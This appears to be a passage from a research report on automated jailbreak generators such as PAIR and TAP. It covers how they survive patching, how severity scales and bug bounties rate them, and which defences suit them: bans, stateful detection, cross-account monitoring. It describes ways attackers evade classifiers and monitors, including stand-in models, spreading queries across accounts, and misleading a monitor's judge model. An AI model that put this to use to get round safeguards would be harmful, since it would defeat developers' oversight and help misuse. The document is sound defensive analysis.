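Publishing a generator also helps defenders, because developers can run it against their own models without bans or message limits and train on whatever gets through. The institute got part of this benefit by sharing its results privately. Both companies have since built defences specifically against the attack, although the institute doesn't report how well they work. Developers who weren't told have only the published outline.

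### Reports of criminal use

Criminals and terrorists use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can use AI models to fix weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks, but don't say that either group automated the work. Timm and colleagues list cases in which lone attackers, a terrorist group and state-backed hackers misused AI models, but don't link any of these cases to a generator.

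These cases are therefore evidence that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but not that they use PAIR, TAP or anything similar. The Boko Haram report does suggest that attackers value a method over a fixed prompt, because a group that trains its members in techniques is teaching them a procedure, although one that people carry out themselves without a program.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that criminals don't use generators. The companies that run the target models hold the clearest records and publish only some of what they find. An attacker who runs a generator against an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any company. But criminals have less reason to use a generator when an unguarded model or a prompt from a forum is good enough.

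### Why blocking one prompt isn't enough

The argument that generators survive patches is that when a developer finds a generated jailbreak in its traffic and blocks that text, the generator can write another. The blocked prompt was written for one request, so nobody was likely to use it again. Blocking a universal prompt, by contrast, takes it away from everyone who relied on it.

A patch that blocks exact text won't stop a generator, which can write new prompts, but developers can also train a classifier on many examples of its output. A generator's prompts come from the same instructions and often the same attacker model, so they tend to share features, such as the fictional or professional settings common in PAIR's prompts. A classifier that learns those features blocks a family of prompts, including some that the generator hasn't written yet.

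A patch of this kind reduces how often the generator's messages succeed, so each answer takes more messages on average. Suppose 10% of its messages succeed before the patch and all requests are equally hard. The chance of an answer within 20 messages is then 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The table shows what happens if a patch makes each message 15 or 240 times less likely to succeed, roughly the reductions a 2024 experiment measured for two kinds of attack.

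| | Success per message | Requests answered within 20 messages | Messages needed per request to answer 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 10% | 88% | 20 |
| 15 times less likely | 0.67% | 13% | About 315 |
| 240 times less likely | 0.042% | 0.8% | About 5,060 |

At five cents a message, the limits in the last column would cost at most $1, $16 and $253 per request. The generator still works after either patch if the attacker can afford the messages and keep an account open long enough to send them. Under the definition used here, a patched procedure can therefore stop being universal at a limit of 20 messages but remain universal at a limit of 5,060.

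### Learning from a single example

Those two reductions come from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which tested six attack strategies, including PAIR, against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Each model had a classifier that screened incoming prompts. The researchers showed the defence a few successful jailbreaks from each strategy, sometimes only one, and measured how well it then blocked new ones.

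Their defences rely on what they call proliferation, in which a language model studies an observed jailbreak and writes imitations of it for other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 imitations for each strategy. Of the five ways they tried using them, the best was to retrain the classifier on the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts.

Retraining the classifier with one example of each strategy reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new jailbreaks from the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies. The researchers included the altered versions to represent attackers who change their methods after a patch. For PAIR, the altered version disguised some of the words. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more ordinary questions than before.

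Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, about 1.3% did. Using the best model instead of the weakest to write the imitations cut the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next.

Another of the five defences had a language model write search patterns that match the text of known jailbreaks. It was very effective against new jailbreaks from the same strategies, but lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered versions than the retrained classifier did. We would expect this from the original argument, because matching text is closer to blocking a single prompt than a whole family.

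In effect, the developer in this experiment also uses a generator. Proliferation takes one jailbreak and a list of requests, and writes a new prompt for each request. The developer has some advantages over the attacker, because it can produce thousands of prompts without sending any through a monitored account, and its prompts don't all have to work. Some of the imitations in the paper lost the harmful goal, but the retraining still worked.

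### Attackers who respond to the patch

The headline figures are averages over six strategies, including PAIR. Some of the others reuse a recognisable template, which is probably easier to learn, so the results are less reassuring about PAIR than those averages suggest.

More importantly, the test jailbreaks appear to have come from fixed sets that Peng and colleagues prepared in advance, so PAIR didn't get to revise its prompts when the patched classifier refused them. That ability is supposed to help it survive a patch. The altered versions partly make up for this, but they test only changes the researchers thought of. Nasr and colleagues showed how large the gap between fixed and tuned attacks can be. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks around it.

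They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from stored conversations, and patching can't begin until it does. If a single answer could do serious damage, the patch would come too late, so the researchers consider the approach better suited to misuse that needs a long series of exchanges. For example, a patch could interrupt a weapons project that takes 40 questions, provided the developer notices it partway through.

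An attacker may finish before the developer patches the model. PAIR averaged 79 messages per success in He and colleagues' tests, so getting 40 answers would take 3,160 messages, or about four and a half hours at one message every five seconds. Jailbreaking a well-guarded model would take longer, but the attacker would still have plenty of time if the developer updated its classifier once a month.

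### Keeping classifiers up to date

Later work treats patching as routine, and *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) shows why a classifier needs it. The paper tested LlamaGuard-8B, a publicly available classifier, on jailbreaks that used three kinds of disguise the classifier had not seen before. It caught 50%, 20% and 12% of them, depending on the disguise.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the company Sangfor updates a classifier that it runs for its customers. Sangfor's security staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customer reports, internal tests, research papers and online forums. For each technique, they write a description and gather at least 30 examples. An AI agent works out how the technique changes a request, then applies the same changes to other requests to produce new training data. This is the same idea as proliferation, but it starts with more examples and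 more human work.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) proposes automating this. Its system searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers at an interval the user sets, such as weekly or monthly, and adds them to the material the guardrail consults. It picks datasets partly by popularity. This should work well against a generator in a public toolkit, because its prompts will soon appear in datasets, but it would do little against one that a group has modified and kept private.

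Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI rarely copied public jailbreaks word for word, because they expect companies to patch exact prompts that circulate widely. Instead, they built new versions that used the same mechanisms. They didn't test the original prompts for comparison, so their expectation about patching is a professional judgement. In their tests, the mechanisms still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the same search found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

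Results from two versions of Grok suggest that a developer can block universal jailbreaks in a whole domain. The expert-guided search found ten for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Timm and colleagues don't report what the company changed. They attribute the strength of the best-defended models to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, which suggests that blocking families of attacks is possible but slow.

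Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers have since found a universal jailbreak that got even GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those models, to help with cyberattacks.

### Whether developers hear about the procedure

A developer can patch only what it knows about, and most reporting channels are better for reporting prompts than procedures. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But Google's in-product forms let a user flag a harmful reply, not describe the method that produced it. If someone used a generator, Google would receive only one of the many bespoke prompts it could write.

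Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues' method did. They are right that a known family can be fixed quickly, but the evidence doesn't show that the fix lasts against an attacker who adapts.

Companies don't always respond to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks in the weapons domains, but their confidentiality agreements stop participants from publishing what they find, and it isn't clear whether participants may tell other companies. These limits matter more for a generator, because its user can point it at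 another company's model. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks does allow researchers to tell other affected companies.

### Novices, skilled individuals and funded groups

Novices can easily obtain a generator, and they can start the newer tools without writing code. But they are less likely to have a strong attacker model that won't refuse, and they are the users least able to check the answers. After a developer patches the whole family, novices have to wait for the toolkit's maintainers to update it. So for novices, the sharing premise holds for the software but not for the ability to get usable answers, and the survival premise holds only against developers that block prompts one at a time.

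The sharing premise holds for a skilled individual who can program, because they can combine a public toolkit with a retrained open-weight attacker and judge the answers in a subject they know. They can also change the attacker's instructions after a patch, which gets past any defence that blocks only exact prompts. If the developer retrains its classifiers often, though, they would have to keep redoing this work and would accumulate failed attempts each time. The survival premise therefore holds only in part, and it is weakest in the domains that developers guard most heavily.

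A funded group depends least on a generator being public, because it can pay for the weeks of work needed to reproduce a withheld method, and $32,000 is a small sum for a state or a large criminal organisation. If the group keeps its version private, developers won't find examples in public datasets and will have to catch the attack in their own traffic. The premise that a generator survives patches is most plausible for this user, but that is an inference from how the defences work. No published experiment appears to have run an adaptive generator against a production system through several rounds of patches and recorded how many messages each answer took after each patch.

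## How jailbreak severity ratings would score a generator

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak has to decide how urgently to respond, but until 2026 the industry had no agreed way to compare jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed a rating scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed another in November. Both cover only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Under either scale, a generator's rating depends on whether the reviewer scores the program or one of the prompts it wrote.

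### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government, which had learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, barred foreign nationals inside and outside the country from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the think tank CNAS published while Fable 5 was still offline, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. It also reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the government issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

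CNAS quotes Anthropic describing the jailbreak as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and saying that the only evidence was verbal. The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. These descriptions are hard to compare because Anthropic's was about how many tasks the jailbreak unlocked and the administration's was about who reported it. Neither established how much it would help an attacker.

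Anthropic later tested this by giving the same work to other models. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a separate dispute, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after launch and Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

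The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

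A 99% block rate protects less against a program that keeps trying. If 1% of the program's messages got through and each attempt were independent, it would have an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 messages and a 63% chance in 100. The consequences would be small in this case, because Anthropic says whatever gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs. With a more dangerous technique, the remaining 1% would matter a great deal.

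### Two scales with similar axes

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 also has four axes, each running from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes what the lowest and highest scores on the Forum's axes mean, and the table sets them beside Anthropic's:

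| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain. 0: none. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Capability gain. 0: no improvement on existing models and tools. 3: similar to a model without safeguards |
| Range of tasks | Breadth. 0: works on a single vulnerability. Higher for more targets, tasks and attack types | Capability scope. 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without specific redesign |
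| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization. Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | Ease of deployment. 0: a knowledgeable person must steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack task with little effort |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability. 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Full score: already public | Ease of discovery. 0: needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

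The Forum groups its axes into severity and likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. It is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals strikingly similar, but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the Forum's version. Some overlap is unsurprising, since Anthropic said in June that it was drafting a shared framework with Microsoft, Google and other companies.

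Capability gain is the most important axis in both severity ratings. If the gain is zero, Anthropic rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Its example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would score highly, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

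This rule would give most published successes of PAIR and TAP a rating of zero. Their best results are on old or openly available models, and an attacker gains little from breaking a model that is no more capable than one without safeguards. A reviewer can therefore rate a generator only against a particular target model at a particular time, and the rating could rise as soon as the same program worked on a stronger target.

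### Scoring a prompt and the program that wrote it

Suppose a publicly available generator gets a well-guarded frontier model to complete most tasks in a varied set of offensive cyber tasks, using up to 100 messages per task. One of its prompts gets the model to write an exploit for a single software flaw, which weaker models can't do. The scores below are one reading of the published descriptions, not ratings that Anthropic or the Forum has issued. Scores on Anthropic's last three axes are in words because its descriptions don't define every step.

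| Axis | One prompt, Anthropic | Generator, Anthropic | One prompt, Forum | Generator, Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Range of tasks | Zero | High | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of use | High | Middle | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of obtaining it | Middle | Full | 2 | 3 |
| Simple total | | | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The capability gain is the same for both because the exploit is the same. But this overrates the generator, since the reviewer sees only a prompt that worked. Anthropic lowers the gain when a technique produces many outputs and the user needs expertise to pick out the good ones. A generator has this problem if its judge accepts false successes.

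The Forum's totals differ only because of breadth. The prompt works on one flaw, so it scores zero for breadth under both schemes. The generator's breadth score under the Forum's scheme depends on what "redesign" means. If it means work by a person, the generator needs none and scores 3. If any change to the prompt counts, the generator redesigns its attack for every task, and its score would be near zero.

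The prompt scores higher on ease of use. Anyone who has it can paste it in, while a user of the generator must find a capable attacker model that won't refuse and a judge they can trust. Anthropic's first outline of this axis, from June, gave low scores to jailbreaks that take "a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries". A generator takes many retries but little skilled prompting, so it meets only one of those two conditions. The July draft describes the axis in terms of human effort and skill, which favours the generator, because a program that fails 99 times before it succeeds takes its user hardly any effort.

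On the last axis, the generator gets the top score because anyone can download it. The prompt scores lower because nobody has published it, although anyone can run the generator on the same flaw and get a similar prompt. The prompt seems to fit best at a middle step on Anthropic's scale, which SecurityBrief UK describes as being for techniques that testers can find with standard red-teaming effort.

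A private generator that took months of specialist work to build would instead get zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. A zero on the equivalent Forum axis would lower its total there from 10 to 7, the same as for the single prompt. The lower score makes sense if the axis is meant to measure how quickly a jailbreak will spread, but less sense if the developer is worried about the attackers who built the generator, because they already have it.

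The gap between the program and the prompt might also shrink when the Forum combines the scores. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain works as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. If it limits the final rating, the two could end up in the same band, since their capability gain is the same.

A points formula from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, separates the two more sharply. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a "tactic" out of 10:

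score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of companies whose models the tactic works on, M is the share of models it works on, and R is the share of subjects someone can adapt it to. F, for fidelity, measures how much prohibited content the model produces. In 0DIN's worked example, a tactic works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, and scores 6.95. A generator with those results would get the same score. A custom jailbreak with the same fidelity that works on only one model and one subject would get 3.05.

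The formula's four weights add up to 1, leaving no weight for effort. A generator that needs two messages per answer therefore scores the same as one that needs 2,000. Anthropic's and the Forum's ratings do have an axis on which effort counts.

### Does "technique" include a program?

Anthropic's draft uses the word "technique" throughout, and its wording fits a generator fairly well. Anthropic defines breadth as the number of distinct tasks on which the same technique works. It also measures the effort needed to turn a technique, which it calls a recipe, into a working attack. A finished prompt would need very little further work. A generator's user starts with a recipe, and the program does the work of turning it into an attack.

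CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same additional text gets prohibited answers to many different requests. A generator would not qualify because it adds different text each time. But CNAS also proposes a four-part rating that describes universality as whether someone can use a jailbreak for one request, for many in a domain, or for many across several domains. A generator could score highly on that description.

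CNAS's other three axes are the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, its depth and its diffusion. Depth means whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum has a separate axis for depth. It would matter for PAIR and TAP because they look for a single message that works, and that message may not keep the model cooperating over a long task. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute took hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to agentic work.

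For diffusion, CNAS ranks a published prompt above a published technique, presumably because a technique takes more skill to use. That ordering is right for a technique described in a paper. It's less clearly right for a program with a menu, which a novice can run almost as easily as they can paste a prompt, and which keeps working on new requests.

If "technique" is read too broadly, it would cover "let a language model revise the prompt until one works". With unlimited attempts, that succeeds against almost any model, as random guessing does. The reviewer therefore needs to rate a named program with a given attacker model, set of instructions and message limit. The published descriptions of the axes don't require a message limit, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still rate the same generator differently.

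The rating also depends on what the reporter submits. If someone sends Anthropic one working prompt from a generator, Anthropic will probably rate only that prompt unless the reporter says a generator produced it. CNAS recommends that US agencies reproduce each reported attack "and its variants" and test it on models from different companies. This would be more likely to reveal a generator behind a single report, though CNAS doesn't say how many variants the agencies should try.

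### Bounties for answering every question

Bug-bounty payout rules also determine whether a generator counts as a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, a generator that answered all eight chemical-weapons questions would have met the condition for the smaller prize. It would probably not have won the larger prize, for a universal jailbreak, because Anthropic counted substantial changes between questions against one of the entries, and a generator changes the prompt for every question.

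Anthropic's current bounty programme is more favourable to a generator because it describes a universal jailbreak as a generalized technique that works whatever the question. A generator uses the same procedure for every question, even though its prompts differ. A bounty that pays only if one prompt gets answers to a fixed set of questions would exclude such a generator, even if it got them all answered.

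Under that stricter rule, the company can quickly check a claim by pasting the prompt in front of each question. It can also tell entrants apart. Otherwise, two people who ran the same public generator could submit different prompts and both claim a discovery. A company might reasonably refuse to pay everyone who submits a prompt generated by PAIR.

A fixed list of questions is a poor test of a generator, because an entrant could submit a program that only looks up jailbreaks written in advance for each question. To rule this out, the company would have to run the program on questions the entrant hasn't seen. That would also keep the entrant's skill from affecting the result.

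The company would also need a message limit. If outcomes are independent, a generator that answers each question with a 75% chance has a 10% chance of answering all eight with one attempt at each. If the entrant can run it three times on each question, the chance rises to 88%. Without a limit, an "all questions" rule rewards repeated attempts as much as a good method. Real questions differ in difficulty, so reruns would help less on the hardest ones.

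Under Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, the draft scale gives a discoverability score of zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, even if other people could rebuild it in a week. Confidentiality protects a fixed prompt for as long as nobody else finds the text, but it gives less protection when the technique is a generator made from public components. For a generator, the reviewer should score how hard it would be to rebuild.

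### Rating only what someone has demonstrated

There is a good case for ignoring the procedure and rating only the harmful answers that someone has obtained. A developer can rerun a prompt, check whether the answer is dangerous, compare it with other models' answers, train a classifier on the prompt, and then measure how often the attack still works. Anthropic did all of this within about two weeks of the Fable 5 order. The government had acted before anyone had made a shared comparison of this kind, and this is a strong argument for requiring demonstrations.

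A generator's reach is much harder to determine because it depends on who runs it and may change with a stronger attacker model, a larger budget or another run. If reviewers rated potential reach, researchers would have a reason to exaggerate it, and developers would have a reason to understate it by testing with a weak attacker model and a small budget.

Other schemes already tend to rate outcomes. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than on the jailbreak technique alone. Thal (2026) describes in *JEF Framework Expansion* how 0DIN scores the prohibited content in a model's output from 0 to 100 and uses the result in its overall rating. A reviewer can check such a score without knowing how anyone found the prompt.

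Rating answers alone would still underestimate a generator. Suppose a developer receives 50 reports, each containing a prompt that works on a different vulnerability. Every prompt gets zero for breadth, so none is treated as urgent, although one program may have written them all. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a rating when a jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk, or when it exploits something that will take a long time to patch. Both could apply to a generator, but only if the reviewer notices the connection and chooses to raise the rating.

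The Fable 5 case has the same gap. Anthropic compared models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that other models could do the same work. That is good evidence that those outputs were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the method, which might have found more serious flaws in other software. Nothing public suggests that it would have, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest model.

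Reviewers could test a generator directly, instead of choosing between rating its outputs and guessing at its reach. They could run it on new tasks with a fixed attacker model and message limit, then rate the answers it returns. However, a precise estimate takes many tasks. If a generator succeeds on 24 of 30 tasks, its measured success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The reviewer couldn't say with confidence whether it passes a 75% threshold like FAR.AI's, even after a test that could take 3,000 messages at a limit of 100 per task. A developer could do this on its own model for a few serious reports, but not for every prompt that someone submits.

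## Which defences gain priority when the procedure is the threat

A generator has to make failed attempts before it finds a working prompt, and the developer of the target model can see those failures. Someone who already has a working universal prompt sends only one message per question. Defences that act on failed attempts are therefore more useful against a generator than against a universal prompt, as long as the developer acts before the attacker has finished.

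### How many messages an account survives

Suppose each message carries a 2% chance that the developer bans the account. The chance of sending n messages without a ban is 0.98^n, or 55% for the 30 messages a generator might need for one answer. In a project of 40 questions, an attacker with a universal prompt sends 40 messages and has a 45% chance of finishing without a ban. An attacker with a generator sends 1,200 messages, and the chance of finishing without a ban is about three in 100 billion.

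Very light enforcement can therefore work against a generator. The developer needs a ban risk of 1.7% per message to interrupt half of all 40-question projects that use a universal prompt. A risk of 0.058%, or about one ban per 1,700 messages, is enough to interrupt half of those that use the generator.

These sums assume that every message carries the same risk and that the outcomes are independent. In practice, the risk comes mostly from messages that trip a safeguard, which a working universal prompt rarely does. The equal-risk assumption therefore understates the difference between the two attackers. If only failed messages carry the 2% risk, the result depends on how often the generator's messages succeed:

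| Messages that succeed | Failures per answer | Chance of getting one answer before a ban | Expected bans over 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 98% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 85% | 7 |
| 1% | 99 | 34% | 79 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 5% | 800 |

The developer can make the outcomes dependent to its own advantage, by treating an account's tenth suspicious message more seriously than its first.

The most doubtful assumption is that a ban ends the project, because an attacker can open a new account and resume the search, using the earlier prompts and replies saved on the attacker's own computer. A ban then only raises the expected cost of each message. If a message costs c, the risk of a ban per message is b and a new account costs a, the expected cost per message is c + ba. At five cents a message, a 2% risk and $10 an account, that is 25 cents. The generator's 1,200 messages cost $300 instead of $60,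 and the universal prompt's 40 messages cost $10 instead of $2. If a new account costs $100, the totals are $2,460 and $82. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to return after one.

Attackers can also hide their failures by searching on their own stand-in model and sending the target only the finished prompts. How much this helps depends on how often those prompts also work on the target. If an attacker could write any number of prompts, and each transferred as often as TAP's prompts for GPT-4 did, getting 40 answers would take about 62 messages to GPT-4 Turbo and 360 to Claude 3 Opus. If each message carried a 2% risk of losing the account, the attacker would keep the account through 62 messages 29% of the time and through 360 messages about once in 1,400 tries. A stand-in therefore hides the search well only if it closely resembles the target, and few attackers have a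 private model that close to a leading one.

Bans would also barely affect a generator that revised its prompts in private and needed to send only one message to a leading model. One method in He and colleagues' comparison often needed only one message to jailbreak a small open-weight model.

### Detecting a search from its pattern

Researchers working on image classifiers were the first to treat the search itself as evidence of an attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) starts from the fact that an attacker who can see only a classifier's labels has to send it long runs of nearly identical images. The sequence looks suspicious even if no single image does.

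Their detector keeps a history of each user's recent images. A neural network turns each image into a code of 256 numbers, and is trained to give similar-looking images similar codes. The detector then measures the average distance between a new image's code and the 50 closest codes in the history. If the distance is too small, it reports an attack, and the developer can close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

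The researchers counted how often the detector caught an attacker before the attack succeeded, which is also the number of accounts the attacker would lose. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but the detector caught one an average of 288 times per altered image and the other 6,377 times. The researchers then designed attacks to evade their own detector by disguising each image before sending it. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time, but the attacker still lost 97 accounts. When they replaced the trained network with a plain comparison of pixels, the attacker lost only 12 accounts using the same attack, so most of the protection came from measuring similarity in a way that was hard to fool.

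Chen and colleagues also calculated how much time and money an attacker would need to avoid detection altogether, assuming the attacker had one account and knew exactly when the detector was about to react. If the developer stored each query for 100 hours, the best attack would take more than a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out the old ones with harmless images, but this would raise the cost of producing one altered image from about $20 to $1,500. Storing the codes would cost the developer at most 14 cents a month per user.

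The idea also applies to PAIR and TAP, because they send the target many variations on one request. But copying the detector unchanged would fail. It compares each query with 50 earlier ones, so it can't react until the user has sent that many, and PAIR averaged only 47.8 messages per request in He and colleagues' tests. A version for language models would have to react sooner or combine evidence from several requests. It would also have to recognise a request that the attacker model keeps reframing, while ignoring ordinary users who rephrase a question because they dislike the answers. Chen and colleagues tested only small images, where similarity is easier to define than in text.

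Their detector also can't flag a search that runs on a stand-in model. An attack that combined the two approaches by training a stand-in on the target's labels lost 82 accounts per success, the fewest of any attack they tried, but it worked only 14% of the time.

Later work was less optimistic about this family of defences. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. The same six researchers also published a conference paper titled *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). But *AdvQDet* (2024) argues that the need to send many similar queries is still a weakness of these attacks. It credits an earlier detector, Blacklight, with resisting attackers who spread their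 queries over many accounts, which detectors that keep a separate history for each user can't do.

### Monitoring across accounts

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployed classifiers. For each system, the attack cost a few hundred dollars and took over 600,000 queries, on accounts that were exempt from bans. The exemption matters as much as the low price. Without it, an attacker sending 660,000 messages would lose about 13,200 accounts if each message carried a 2% risk of a ban, and 660 accounts even if the risk were 0.1%.

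The institute advises developers to use batch-level monitoring, which looks for misuse patterns across many exchanges. One example it gives is banning accounts after repeated flags. It doubts that better classifiers would be enough by themselves, because an automated method can keep improving its attack against any safeguard that judges each exchange separately.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works across accounts while users wait for their replies. A standard monitor first scores each request for suspiciousness. The system then groups the request with similar ones from all users, comparing it only with a summary of each group because comparing it with every stored conversation would take too long. When a request scores high, or a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests from different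 sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests never reach this step, so their users notice almost no delay.

The researchers tested it on simulated traffic in which attackers split a cyberattack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them across different accounts. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

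| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The advantage is modest, and both monitors did worse as ordinary traffic grew. A large developer's traffic contains far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each attack. Refusing one request also doesn't end an attack unless the developer acts on the accounts involved.

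The more relevant result for generators came from two months of testing by six red-teamers, who used 1,159 user IDs and could see how the monitor worked. Brown and colleagues had designed it for attacks split across accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack under different IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. A generator similarly reuses its attack, since its prompts come from one set of instructions and usually one attacker model. But the researchers did not run PAIR or TAP against the monitor, so its value against generators is inferred from human behaviour.

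The red-teamers could also scatter one attack over several groups by changing the vocabulary of their requests, which delayed its discovery. In response, the researchers checked each request against a set of related groups instead of one. Some red-teamers tried to mislead the language model that makes the final decision, and the monitor missed 18% of those sessions.

This monitoring depends on comparing the right accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that when attackers can keep trying through accounts that nobody can connect, monitoring needs reliable links between identities, a cost for new ones, or some other control on how people use the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which shares several authors with Brown and colleagues' paper, also found that attackers could often get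 past an earlier monitor of this kind. Both papers study attackers who split a harmful task into requests that a safeguard should allow individually. PAIR and TAP give a monitor more evidence because they make disguised requests for the harmful content itself and collect refusals.

### A new order of priorities

No published experiment has compared the main defences against the same generator, so the order below is a judgement.

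| Defence | Priority against a shared prompt | Priority against a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-level monitoring | Medium | High |
| Bans and identity checks | Low | High |
| Better classifiers | High | High |
| Testing with generators before release | Low | High |
| Training on generated attacks | Medium | Medium to high |
| Limits on publishing attack code | Medium | High for new methods, low for public ones |
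| Blocking single prompts | High | Low |

#### Bans and identity checks

Bans gain the most priority, along with the monitoring needed to decide whom to ban, because someone running a generator trips a safeguard many times per answer, while someone with a universal prompt may never trip one.

The speed of the response matters as much as its severity. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation that builds products on GPT-5 repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access. The deadline gives an honest business time to find the customer responsible, but a generator would need only a few hours to get 40 answers at the rate PAIR achieved on weakly guarded models.

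OpenAI's faster measures are therefore more useful here. A product can attach an identifier to each of its users, and OpenAI blocks that identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation. OpenAI may also delay replies to a suspicious user until extra checks finish. But the identifiers are optional, and OpenAI tells its customers that blocks work only if the customers stop blocked users from opening new accounts. For OpenAI's own users, *Our commitment to community safety* says that enforcement can include banning a person's other accounts and trying to detect new ones.

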